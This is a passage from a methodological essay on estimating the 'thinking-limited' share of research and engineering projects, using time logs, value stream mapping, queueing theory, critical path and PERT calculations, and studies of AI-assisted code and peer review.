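| Experiment execution | 19.9 | 27.5% | Mostly no, apart from diagnosing faults |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 18.8% | Revising would, waiting for reviewers mostly wouldn't |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 17.1% | Mostly yes, apart from computing time |
| Manuscript preparation | 7.1 | 9.8% | Mostly yes, apart from waiting for co-authors |
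| Results interpretation | 5.9 | 8.1% | Yes |
| Experiment design | 4.6 | 6.4% | Mostly yes, apart from pilot tests |
| Idea and hypothesis generation | 3.8 | 5.2% | Yes |
| Knowledge synthesis | 2.9 | 4.0% | Yes |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 3.1% | Paperwork would, committee dates wouldn't |

Publication is the second-largest item, and much of it is waiting. Moving it out of the cognitive group cuts that group's share from 73% to 54% and lowers the speedup ceiling to about 2.2. Moving ethics approval out as well leaves 51%. Both lower shares are somewhat too low, because authors also revise their papers and answer reviewers during the publication months. Another option is to stop measuring when the team submits its paper, which removes those months from both the cognitive group and the total and gives 66%.

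The cognitive share also varies between projects, from 66% to 83% under the original sorting and from 39% to 78% with publication and ethics approval moved out. One project spent 18 of its 72 months in publication and another spent 1 of its 36, so moving publication out affects them very differently. All eight papers appeared in high-impact journals, and researchers who publish elsewhere may spend less time on revisions.

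Hebenstreit and colleagues included publication because they asked respondents to imagine a future in which journals, reviewers and ethics committees also used powerful AI and had adapted their procedures to it, so even waiting times might shrink. Three of the eight respondents thought that a hundredfold acceleration of publication was plausible for their own project and two thought it was too low, whereas all seven who answered the same question about experiment design thought it was too high. These answers make sense as forecasts about institutions, but they don't show how much of the publication process is thinking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* instead lists regulatory approval, along with clinical trials and shipping, as something that AI can't shortcut however capable it is.

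Another problem with the 73% is that the survey required each person's task months to add up to the length of the project, which works only if tasks never overlap. Suppose a team spends 6 months designing a study, 24 months running it and 12 months analysing the data, and does the first 6 months of analysis while the experiment is still running. The project lasts 36 months, but the task months add up to 42, so a respondent has to drop 6 of them. The reported share of thinking is 18 months out of 36, or 50%, if they drop laboratory months, and 12 months out of 36, or 33%, if they drop analysis months. If thinking were instantaneous, the project would still take 24 months, so the thinking-limited share is 33%, but the form has no instructions on which months to drop.

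Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores overlapping tasks and idle periods, and they believe these two errors partly cancel, but they didn't test this. They also note that many research tasks mix thinking with physical work. One respondent pointed out that revisions appeared under both manuscript preparation and the publication process.

### Why counting tasks doesn't give time

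Some researchers classify tasks without measuring how long they take. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, did this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) to argue that AI is unlikely to automate research before it automates many other jobs. Epoch AI took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, a US database that describes what people do in each occupation, and judged whether someone could do each one with abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability.

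They guessed that 6 of the 14 tasks counted as thinking: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing journal articles, writing grant applications, conferring on health standards and advising other professionals. The other 8 included preparing tissue samples, using instruments such as electron microscopes, and planning and directing studies. Only one of the five tasks that the database rates as most important was among the 6.

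Six of the 14 tasks are reasoning tasks, which is 43%, or 40% if the tasks are weighted by importance. Neither figure measures the share of time spent reasoning, which also depends on how long each task takes. If each of the 6 reasoning tasks took an hour a week and each of the other 8 took four hours, reasoning would take up 6 hours out of 38, or 16%. If the reasoning tasks took four hours each and the others one hour, it would take up 24 hours out of 32, or 75%.

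A task's importance rating is a poor substitute for the hours spent on it. The top-rated task for medical scientists is following strict safety procedures with toxic materials. This takes little time of its own because they do it during other work, yet it counts as much in the list as planning a study.

Epoch AI's question also differs from the test in this section. Teaching a class meets Epoch AI's criterion because it needs only language and reasoning, but a one-hour lecture lasts an hour however fast the lecturer thinks. Planning and directing a study does not meet the criterion, presumably because directing people takes more than reasoning, but faster thinking would shorten the planning. Swapping these two labels would leave the count at 6 out of 14 but change which tasks are counted.

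Epoch AI then used GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three categories: tasks that need only abstract reasoning, tasks that need complex computer skills but no physical presence, and tasks that someone has to be present to do. Epoch AI concluded that much of research involves handling physical things and managing complex work. This is good evidence against the idea that research is nearly all abstract reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how much of a project is limited by thinking, because the second category could include both writing a program and waiting for it to run, and the third could include both judging cells under a microscope and feeding them.

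Knowing how often people do each task helps only a little. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used worker-reported frequencies for 12,495 tasks in the same database to estimate each task's share of an occupation. They point out that these shares represent shares of working time only if all the tasks within an occupation last equally long, which is a poor assumption for research. A chemist might calibrate a meter for five minutes on each of 240 working days and write two grant applications a year, each taking 120 hours. Calibration would then make up 99% of the occasions but only 8% of the hours.

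Longer lists of tasks don't solve this problem. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each. Epoch AI presents it as a first attempt and asks for corrections. A list this detailed would make good headings for a time log, but someone would still have to record the hours.

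Ratings of AI's effect on work also measure several different things. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies, most of which rely heavily on the O\*NET database. Some studies measured exposure to AI, others how far AI could replace or assist workers, and others how much people actually use it. A figure from any of them needs converting before it can be used to estimate how much time thinking takes.

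### Reporting disagreement

Even with a written test, two coders will disagree about discussions, microscope work and anything the log describes in a single vague word. Suppose they independently label 100 hours from a project. They agree that 40 hours are thinking and 35 are not. Only the first coder counts another 15 hours as thinking, and only the second counts the remaining 10.

The first coder's total is 55% and the second's is 50%, which looks like close agreement. In fact they disagree about a quarter of the hours, and the totals match only because most of the disagreements cancel out. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance. These coders agree on 75% of the hours. If they had labelled at random while keeping their own totals, they would have agreed on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50, or 50%. Kappa is the share of the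 possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.5 is a mediocre basis for a published figure.

Both coders counted 40 hours as thinking and disagreed about another 25, so it is more honest to report the share of working time as a range, 40% to 65%. Averaging their totals to get 52.5% would hide the disagreement. Adding more coders wouldn't settle it, because people would still interpret the test differently. A clearer rule might, and so might asking the person who kept the log what they were doing.

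It makes sense to start with the largest disputed category. In the chemists' table, reclassifying handbook look-ups can change the result by at most 3.9 points, whereas reclassifying talk can change it by 19.1. Listening to a few of the conversations for an afternoon would help more than a long debate about reading.

Language models can label thousands of entries cheaply, but they need the same checks. Indeed Hiring Lab's *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025) compared several models as raters of work skills, and some gave highly volatile answers when the researchers repeated the exercise. Running a model several times reveals this instability but not a mistake that the model makes every time, so people should also label a sample of the same entries. If someone adjusts the instructions until the model agrees with their own labels, the agreement shows only that the model can reproduce their opinion.

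Coders should decide on the test for what counts as thinking before anyone adds up the hours, because someone who wants a particular total can find a reason to reclassify almost any disputed category. They should also publish the hours under the original headings, along with each coder's label for each heading. Readers who would exclude talk or include peer review can then work out their own figure.

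## Following a piece of work and timing its waits

Even a careful breakdown of a team's hours leaves out the week that a chemist's sample spends on a shelf waiting for analysis. Finding out how long a project waits, and for what, requires following the sample, drawing or manuscript instead of the person.

Engineers borrowed the method, called value stream mapping, from car factories. A team draws every step that a product goes through and times the gaps between steps. The method is part of "lean" manufacturing, which Toyota developed after the Second World War. Millard (2001) adapted it to design work in *Value Stream Analysis and Mapping for Product Development*, after visiting nine aerospace sites in the United States. His thesis supervisor, McManus (2005), then wrote *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual*, which gives instructions for using it. The manual was written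 for the Lean Aerospace Initiative, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sponsored by the US Air Force and a group of aerospace companies.

### Logging a job

The measurer first chooses a work package, a job with a clear start and finish, such as a drawing change from the first request to the released drawing. The log should record each time someone picks the job up or puts it down, and what the job is waiting for while no one is working on it.

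McManus recommends splitting the process into 10 to 30 tasks and talking to the people who do them, since forms sent by post or email rarely get useful answers. Asking people where their input comes from works better than asking where their output goes, because they know more about what they have to fetch than about what happens to their work afterwards. Old records can also help. For example, the dates on a series of reports may matter more than the contents.

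An observer can follow a live job from desk to desk, but colleagues may treat the job differently when it is being observed. Reconstructing finished jobs from records avoids this, although the records seldom show why a job was waiting. Rework is even harder to measure. When McManus's example team asked engineers how often their tasks had to be repeated, some took the question as criticism and others counted the normal back-and-forth of design as rework.

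McManus uses "cycle time" for the calendar time a task takes and "in-process time" or "touch time" for the hours of continuous work on it, but he warns that nobody has standardised these definitions.

Here is a made-up log for a bracket that cracked in service and needs a new design.

| What happens | Days | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Request waits for the designer, who is busy with other parts | 4 | Wait for a busy person |
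| Designer works out the change and redraws the bracket | 1 | Touch, thinking |
| Drawing waits for the stress analyst | 6 | Wait for a busy person |
| Analyst checks the drawing | 1 | Touch, thinking |
| Order waits for a milling machine | 7 | Wait for a machine |
| Machinist makes the bracket | 1 | Touch, physical |
| Bracket goes through a fatigue test | 5 | Wait for the test |
| Result waits for the monthly approval meeting | 4 | Wait for a date |
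| Engineers go through the result and approve the design | 1 | Touch, thinking |

The job takes 30 days, and people think about it on 3 of them, so thinking takes up 10% of the elapsed time. The thinking-limited share could be much larger, because the definition treats all thinking as instantaneous, including the thinking that keeps the designer and the analyst busy with other parts. If their other work is all thinking, the 10 days of waiting for them also disappear, and the share rises to 43%. If the engineers also stop waiting for the monthly meeting, it rises to 57%. The maximum speedups for shares of 10%, 43% and 57% are 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3 times.

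The remaining 13 days depend on physical processes and equipment. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the fatigue test or free the milling machine. It might even lengthen the machine's queue, because designers who finish sooner send it more orders.

The log therefore has to include what a busy person is doing. If the analyst spends most of the week supervising tests in a laboratory, instantaneous thinking would barely reduce her backlog. The 43% figure also holds only if no tasks on the project overlap, and to check this a measurer has to map how the tasks depend on each other.

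### What aerospace companies found

According to McManus's manual, engineers judged that 31% of the hours they charged added value directly to the task, 29% went on necessary support such as setting up, and 40% were pure waste. The manual also reports that when researchers tracked work packages instead, they found that nobody was working on a given package 62% of the time, even though the engineers were busy.

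A package is active for 38% of the time, and if 31% of that activity adds value, it receives value-adding work for about 12% of the time (0.31 × 0.38). This is the manual's best-known figure.

The two inputs differ a lot in quality. *Bridging Design and Manufacturing in the Lean Enterprise* (Haggerty, 2005), a lecture at MIT, attributes the waste shares to a workshop opinion survey and the 62% to a detailed study at a member company. McManus himself calls the combined figure notional, and a note in the manual says that combining separate studies in this way is "not strictly valid". One reason is that charged hours differ from elapsed hours. For example, a one-hour meeting of five engineers adds five charged hours but only one elapsed hour.

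Even if the 12% figure were sound, it wouldn't measure thinking. The engineers count an analysis that nobody needed as waste, but somebody still had to think it through, and the package would have moved on sooner if they had thought faster. If nearly all the active time is thinking, the relevant figure is closer to 38%, which limits the overall speedup from faster thinking to 1.6 times, compared with 1.14 times for the 12% figure.

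The 62% also depends on which hours count. The manual gives it as a percentage of "actual hours", which probably means working hours, since its worked example uses eight-hour days. If so, someone is working on the package for about 15 hours of a 40-hour week, or 9% of the 168 hours in a calendar week.

Sampling can distort an idle share too. Haggerty describes the 62% as the proportion of tasks idle at any given time, and such a count gives long jobs extra weight. Suppose half of a team's jobs take 2 days with no waiting, and the other half take 20 days, 18 of them spent waiting. The average job waits for 45% of its duration, but on a typical day about 82% of the open jobs would be waiting, because the slow ones stay open longer. Both figures are correct, but a forecast for a typical job needs the 45% figure.

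Other evidence in the manual points to a lot of idle time. Companies that held improvement events found that jobs in the processes they examined were idle 75% to 90% of the time, although they had picked those processes because they were bottlenecks. In a training simulation of an engineering office with a mix of easy and hard jobs, queues alone left jobs idle more than half the time.

The most useful evidence comes from a company that reorganised its release of engineering drawings so that they moved through one at a time with almost no waiting. It also cut the number of required signatures by 63% without removing any significant engineering or checking. The average time fell greatly and its variation fell even more, though the manual shows this only in a chart without numbers. The share of released drawings that needed rework dropped from 66% to less than 3%.

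The company saved few engineering hours. If reworking a drawing had taken as many hours as preparing it the first time, the drop in rework alone would have cut engineering hours by more than a third. Rework must therefore have taken fairly few hours, and the main effect of a defect was probably that the drawing had to wait in the queues again.

The company in this case removed waiting by changing who passed work to whom, without anyone thinking faster or any physical process speeding up. Haggerty also describes a similar case involving design changes for the F-16 fighter. Requests used to sit in a backlog at one department after another. After the reorganisation, a coordinator called a meeting and the departments worked on the change at the same time, which cut the time by 75%. Some of the waiting recorded in a log as due to people may therefore have little to do with how fast they think,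 and managers could remove it today.

### Why a faster reviewer can save more than the review time

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how much waiting faster thinking would remove. In the simplest case, a single reviewer handles manuscripts in the order they arrive. The manuscripts arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies widely. The service time is the average time to review one manuscript. The reviewer's utilisation is the fraction of her time she spends reviewing, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by the service time.

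A new manuscript has to wait for everything already on her desk and then for its own review. If there are L manuscripts ahead of it on average, its time in the system is

time in system = L × service time + service time

(With times this variable, the review in progress needs, on average, a full service time to finish.) The average number of manuscripts on the desk also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time that each one spends there. Replacing L with that product turns the first term into utilisation × time in system, and rearranging gives

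time in system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

If a review takes 1 day and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a manuscript spends 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 days, with her, 4 of them waiting. If she works twice as fast and manuscripts arrive at the same rate, each review takes 0.5 days and she is busy 40% of the time. A manuscript then spends 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83 days, with her, which is a sixth of the original time.

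Touch time is 1 day in 5, so putting a share of 20% and a twofold speedup into Amdahl's formula would have predicted an overall speedup of only 1.11. That calculation assumes that the 4 days of waiting stay the same, but the manuscript waits only because the reviewer is working on others. If she worked instantaneously there would be no queue, so the thinking-limited share of this process is 100%, not 20%.

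The busier the reviewer, the larger the difference. In this table, times are in units of the original service time.

| Utilisation at first | Time in system at first | Time in system at double speed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 3 times |
| 80% | 5 | 0.83 | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 | 0.91 | 11 times |
| 95% | 20 | 0.95 | 21 times |

Real queues usually have a smaller effect than this. If every review took the same time, the 80% case would start at 3 units instead of 5 and the speedup would be 4.5. Reviewers also choose what to do first, so an urgent manuscript may hardly wait at all. McManus notes that companies often walk an urgent job through the process this way, but that it stops working with as few as two urgent jobs, because they pile up in front of the slowest task. An urgent job's log is useful because it shows roughly how long the work takes without a queue.

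The formula also implies that the fraction of time a job spends waiting equals the utilisation, so packages that are idle 62% of the time would mean engineers are busy 62% of the time. But McManus describes engineers who are busy all the time. Aerospace offices evidently don't work like the simplest queue, so putting the 62% into the formula wouldn't reliably predict what faster engineers would achieve.

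### When more work arrives

The sixfold gain depends on arrivals staying the same. If the reviewer works twice as fast but twice as many manuscripts arrive, her utilisation stays at 80% and the time in the system falls from 5 days to 2.5, only a twofold gain. If arrivals rise by 20% and her speed doesn't change, her utilisation reaches 96% and the time in the system rises to 25 days. If arrivals rise by 25%, the queue keeps growing.

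Something like this has happened in software, where AI tools now write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

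The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If reviews had already filled more than half of the reviewers' capacity and nothing else had changed, the formula would predict an endless queue.

The company kept up with reviews partly because people did more of them, but mostly because it moved much of the work to software. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment.

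The timing data show why a log should include what kind of review each job received. He and colleagues report the 90th percentile, the time that the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. For pull requests that received a substantive human review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, because more and more changes skipped the slower human review. Someone looking only at the overall figure could conclude that the company had fixed the bottleneck.

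They also compared pull requests the company had labelled AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. The time from the first saved change to opening the pull request was only about 3% shorter, but this measure misses any thinking or prompting a developer did before that first save.

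The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. The changes the company labeled as AI may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The monthly figures for the slowest tenth are noisy. The shares of changes merged and later reverted stayed roughly flat, which is some evidence that lighter reviewing didn't cause a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues note that these measures miss defects that surface later.

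The definition of a thinking-limited share assumes that everyone's thinking speeds up at once, but tools arrive unevenly. At this company, writing code got faster but careful human review did not. A forecast of the tools' effect on a single change, based on this definition, would have predicted a shorter review queue, but the queue grew for changes that received a substantive human review.

### Seventeen weeks for six hours of work

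Scientific peer review has an even larger gap between touch time and elapsed time. The 17 weeks that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite contain 680 working hours. A reviewer's six hours are about 0.9% of those working hours, or 0.2% of all hours including nights and weekends.

The queue formula gives an implausible result here. For a six-hour review to take 680 hours, the reviewer would have to be busy 99.1% of the time, and doubling her speed would then cut the 17 weeks to about six hours. Much of the time probably goes on editors looking for willing reviewers, on reviewers who leave the job until the deadline, and on a last report that arrives after the others. Faster thinking might shorten some of these delays, since busy people turn down invitations and put things off, but not in the way the formula describes.

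A journal could keep a log to narrow the estimate of how much of peer review is limited by thinking. Its submission system probably already records when an editor invites each reviewer, when reviewers accept, when their reports arrive and when the editor decides. The journal would still need to ask reviewers when they first opened the manuscript and what they were doing before that. Without those answers, the estimate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%.

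Submissions are also likely to rise. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues, without measurements, that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review the papers.

If AI took over reviewing completely, the queue for reviewers might nearly disappear, but trials so far have mostly found that AI reviews supplement human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 in which 53.9% of the authors and committee members who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. Of those who answered, 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI reviews had changed their view of a paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI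 reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had picked out, but agreed with them on only about half of the specific criticisms.

An extra AI review doesn't reduce the six hours a human spends on a paper, and may add to them if the human has to read the AI's review too. A forecast of how long peer review will take therefore needs assumptions about both the number of submissions and reading speed. If human reviewers keep reading every paper at their present pace, more submissions will make peer review take longer than 17 weeks.

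## Finding the critical path through dependent tasks

The steps in the cracked bracket's log happened one after another, so adding up their durations gave the length of the job. In most projects some tasks overlap, so a measurer also needs to know which tasks had to wait for others. The measurer can then use the length of each task to work out how much sooner the project would have ended if thinking had taken no time.

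Two American organisations developed the method in the late 1950s. In late 1956, engineers at the chemical company DuPont began looking into planning construction projects by computer, and the computer maker Remington Rand assigned James Kelley to help them. Kelley and DuPont's Morgan Walker presented the resulting critical path method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). In January 1958 the US Navy started a similar project, PERT, to track the contractors developing its submarine-launched missile. The US Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) gives several reasons why research is harder to schedule than other work. One is that the schedule has to include "intellectual activity" as well as physical activity, which is easier to measure.

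Both groups wanted to predict when a project would finish. The same arithmetic works on a project that has already finished.

### The calculation

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new coating keeps steel from rusting. The table lists the team's eight tasks, how many weeks each takes and which tasks it has to wait for. The last three columns give the results of the calculation, in weeks from the start of the project.

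| Task | Kind | Weeks | Has to wait for | Earliest start | Latest start | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan the study | Thinking | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Delivery of the chemicals | Waiting | 6 | A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C. Write the analysis program | Thinking | 4 | A | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| D. Coat the steel samples | Physical | 2 | B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| E. Leave samples in salt spray | Waiting | 8 | D | 11 | 11 | 0 |
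| F. Measure the coating on spare samples | Physical | 1 | D | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| G. Analyse the results | Thinking | 3 | C, E, F | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| H. Write the paper | Thinking | 4 | G | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The calculation goes through the list once forwards and once backwards. Going forwards, a task can start as soon as the last of the tasks it waits for has finished:

earliest start = the largest (earliest start + duration) among the tasks it waits for

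The team can't analyse the results until it has the program (ready in week 7), the coating measurements (week 12) and the salt-spray test results (week 19), so the analysis starts in week 19. The paper is finished in week 26, making the project 26 weeks long.

Going backwards from week 26, the calculation finds how late each task could start without delaying the end:

latest start = the smallest latest start among the tasks that wait for it − its own duration

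The salt-spray test has to begin by week 11 and the coating measurements by week 18, so the coated samples have to be ready by week 11. To meet that date, the team has to start coating by week 9.

A task's float is how long it can slip without delaying the project. It equals the task's latest start minus its earliest start. The tasks with no float form the critical path, which here is A, B, D, E, G and H.

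Thinking takes 14 of the 17 weeks in which someone is working, or 82% of the working time if each task occupies one person. It takes 10 of the 26 weeks on the critical path, or 38%. To find the thinking-limited share, the measurer sets all four thinking tasks to zero and recalculates the project's length, which falls to 16 weeks for the delivery, the coating and the salt spray. The project ends 10 weeks sooner, so the thinking-limited share is also 38% and the speedup ceiling is about 1.6. The four weeks spent on the program don't affect this result because the team wrote it while waiting for the chemicals.

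### When the critical path moves

In the coating project, the share of the critical path spent on thinking equals the thinking-limited share only because that path is still the longest after the thinking time is removed. Often, removing the thinking time makes another path the longest.

Suppose a team spends 20 weeks designing the control software for a new pump while a workshop spends 15 weeks fabricating the pump. The team then tests the two together for 5 weeks. The project takes 25 weeks, and its critical path is the design followed by the testing. If the design took no time, the project would still need 15 weeks of fabrication and 5 of testing, or 20 weeks in total. That is a speedup of only 1.25, so the thinking-limited share is 20%. Thinking fills 80% of the original critical path, which would suggest a speedup ceiling of 5, but that figure ignores the fabrication done in parallel.

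| Speed of thinking | Weeks of design | Project length | Length predicted from the 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 25 weeks | 25 weeks |
| A third faster | 15 | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 2 times faster | 10 | 20 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 10 times faster | 2 | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 20 weeks | 5 weeks |

The prediction is right until faster thinking has shortened the design to the length of the fabrication. From then on the fabrication sets the finishing date, and further gains in thinking speed don't bring it forward. Thinking only a third faster would be enough to get the whole benefit. The measurer therefore has to recalculate the whole network whenever a task's length changes, because a share calculated from the old critical path is valid only for small changes.

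When Kelley and Walker presented their method, an engineer from Boeing asked what happens if shortening a schedule replaces the critical path with a new one. Walker answered that compressing a schedule adds critical paths, but the old one never drops out. This is true of their method because a manager pays for every week cut from a task, and would stop shortening the design at 15 weeks, when further cuts would no longer shorten the project. But faster thinking speeds up every thinking task, whether or not the project finishes sooner. With instantaneous thinking, the design has 15 weeks of float and is no longer critical.

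If fabrication and testing took no time and the design stayed at its old speed, the pump project would also take 20 weeks. Speeding up only the design, or only fabrication and testing, therefore saves at most 5 weeks, and the other 15 weeks can be saved only if both go faster. A low thinking-limited share doesn't mean that faster workshops would save the rest of the time.

In large projects most tasks have float. Kelley and Walker's first full test was a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers divided into 393 construction jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The plan also included 156 design and delivery constraints, and only seven of the deliveries were critical. The company's regular schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list of critical deliveries, so even experienced planners can't reliably pick out the critical path by eye. The calculation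 suggested that the plant could be finished two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for 1% more in direct costs. But the company didn't run the project on this schedule, so nobody tested those savings.

DuPont used the method for maintenance at its Louisville plant, where the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker credit this mainly to better analysis of the work, and they expected that speeding up the critical jobs would cut the average further, to 78 hours. The first 32 hours were saved by thinking more carefully about the order of the jobs. A thinking-limited share doesn't include gains like these, because it is calculated with the task network unchanged.

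### Loops and rework

The calculation works only if the tasks never loop back. If a design depends on a test result and the test depends on the design, neither has an earliest start time. Yet engineers often go back and change earlier work. *Use of Dependency Structure Matrices for Product Development Cycle Time Reduction* (Browning, 1998) cites a study by Osborne, which found that this repeated work took up 13% to 70% of development time in semiconductor projects at Intel.

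A design structure matrix shows where the loops are. It lists the tasks in their usual order down the side and across the top. An X means the task in that row needs information from the task in that column. Here is a small one for a metal part.

| | Design | Prototype | Calculation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the part (2 weeks) | | | X | |
| Make a prototype (4 weeks) | X | | | |
| Calculate its strength (1 week) | X | | | |
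| Test the prototype (3 weeks) | | X | X | |

An X below the diagonal shows information passing to a later task. The X in the top row is above the diagonal, so it shows information going back to an earlier task. Here, the calculation may show that the part is too weak and has to be redesigned. According to *What Is a Design Structure Matrix (DSM)?*, some people draw the matrix the other way round, so a reader should check which convention applies.

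Suppose the calculation rejects the design half the time, and the engineers then repeat everything from the design onwards. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. Each round takes 7 weeks, so the project takes 17 weeks on average, including the final test. Thinking (the design and the calculation) accounts for 6 of those weeks, or 35%.

If the engineers did the calculation before making the prototype, each round would take only 3 weeks, and the project would take 13 weeks on average, with two rounds, one prototype and one test. Thinking would still take 6 weeks but would be 46% of the total, and the speedup ceiling would rise from about 1.5 to 1.9. A network without the loop would have given 10 weeks and a share of 30%. The order of the tasks and the chance of failure therefore both affect the share, even when the length of each task stays the same.

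The usual first step in analysing such a matrix is to reorder the tasks so that the marks above the diagonal are as close to it as possible. Browning gives the example of someone who should inspect a pair of shoes before putting them on. Some loops are unavoidable. In a 14-task cartridge project in *What Is a Design Structure Matrix (DSM)?*, the designs of the cartridge, its mould and its assembly tooling all depend on one another, so the engineers have to start with an assumption about one of them and correct it later.

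Browning distinguishes between shortening each round and reducing the number of rounds. Faster thinking shortens the desk work in each round, whereas better thinking or coordination could also lead to fewer rounds and therefore fewer prototypes. For a project with many failed prototypes, the thinking-limited share could therefore greatly underestimate what a more capable designer would achieve.

Browning also warns against simply running tasks in parallel to save time, because a task that starts before its inputs have settled often has to be redone.

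### An aircraft design at Boeing

*An Integrated Method for Managing Complex Engineering Projects* (Cho, 2001) analysed the preliminary design of an uncrewed aircraft at Boeing. The project had 14 tasks, from setting requirements to writing the proposal. Boeing's data gave an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each task, along with the probability that a change in one task would force people to redo part of another. For example, engineers checking the structure's strength might find that its shape had to change.

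If rework is ignored, the critical path runs through 11 of the 14 tasks. Their most likely durations add up to 120 days, but this underestimates the average total because most tasks can overrun by more than they can finish early. For example, drawing up the initial structural geometry would most likely take 15 days, but could take as few as 14.3 or as many as 26.3.

PERT allows for this by combining the three estimates. Its usual formulas are

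expected duration = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

standard deviation = (pessimistic − optimistic) / 6

For the structural geometry these give 16.8 days and 2 days. Adding the expected durations along the path gives 127 days for the project. A simple average of the three estimates, which is the correct mean for a triangular distribution, gives more weight to the extremes and raises the total to 133 days. Cho then simulated the project 2,000 times, choosing durations at random and repeating work with the given probabilities.

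| Calculation | Length of the design |
|---|---|
| Most likely durations along the critical path | 120 days |
| PERT's expected durations along the same path | 127 days |
| Simple averages of the three estimates | 133 days |
| Cho's simulation, including rework | 147 days |

The best guesses are 27 days below the simulated average. About half of the gap comes from lopsided durations, and most of the rest comes from rework.

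PERT misjudges the uncertainty by much more. If the tasks vary independently, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 days for the whole path, compared with 17 days in the simulation. A manager relying on the PERT figures would have thought a 147-day design almost impossible, although that was the simulation's average.

Expected durations can also mislead when tasks run in parallel, as Kelley and Walker noticed in 1959. Suppose two parallel tasks are each equally likely to take 4 weeks or 6, so each takes 5 weeks on average. The next task has to wait for the slower one. There is only a 1 in 4 chance that both take 4 weeks, so the next task starts after 5.5 weeks on average, rather than the 5 weeks PERT would estimate.

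Uncertain durations can also change which path is critical. Cho simulated a project to move an Italian warehouse's work to a European distribution centre. The most common critical path occurred in 63% of the runs and the next most common in 28%. To forecast the effect of faster thinking on such a project, one would recalculate each run with the thinking tasks shortened and average the time saved.

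The Boeing result depends on the model as well as the data. An earlier simulation of the same project gave an average of 141 days and a standard deviation of only 8, mainly because it left out some of the rework caused by other rework. In Cho's own variations, the average ranged from 138 to 152 days. The shortest average came from letting some tasks start on preliminary information, even though people then had to redo half of their early work. These are all simulated averages based on estimates, not records of how long Boeing took.

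Nearly all 14 tasks were desk work, so the thinking-limited share of this design phase could be close to 100%, minus the time engineers spent waiting for computer analyses to run. This figure wouldn't apply to the whole project, because the phase ended before anyone built or flew the aircraft.

### Shared people and machines

A basic network also assumes that every task gets the people and equipment it needs as soon as it can start. In one of Kelley and Walker's cases, the schedule needed 27 mechanics, but only 8 were available. Allowing for the shortage made the critical path about 20% longer. In Cho's warehouse project, limits on staff and equipment added only 0.2 days to an average of 157 days.

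Staffing can affect the thinking-limited share even more than it affects the project's length. Suppose one engineer both designs the pump's software and builds the pump. She can't do both at once, so the project takes 20 + 15 + 5, or 40 weeks. Without the thinking it would take 20 weeks, so the share is 50% and the ceiling is 2. With a separate workshop, the share was only 20%, even though the hours of thinking and building were the same.

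When two tasks need the same person or machine, the measurer can add a link between them, as if the second needed the first one's result. Kelley and Walker advised planners against this, because three jobs that need the same crew could go in any of six orders, and writing one order into the plan hides the others. This is mostly not a problem for a finished project, since the jobs happened in only one order. But the measurer should label the link as a shared person or machine, because that link may not matter once thinking speeds up.

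### Rebuilding the network of a finished project

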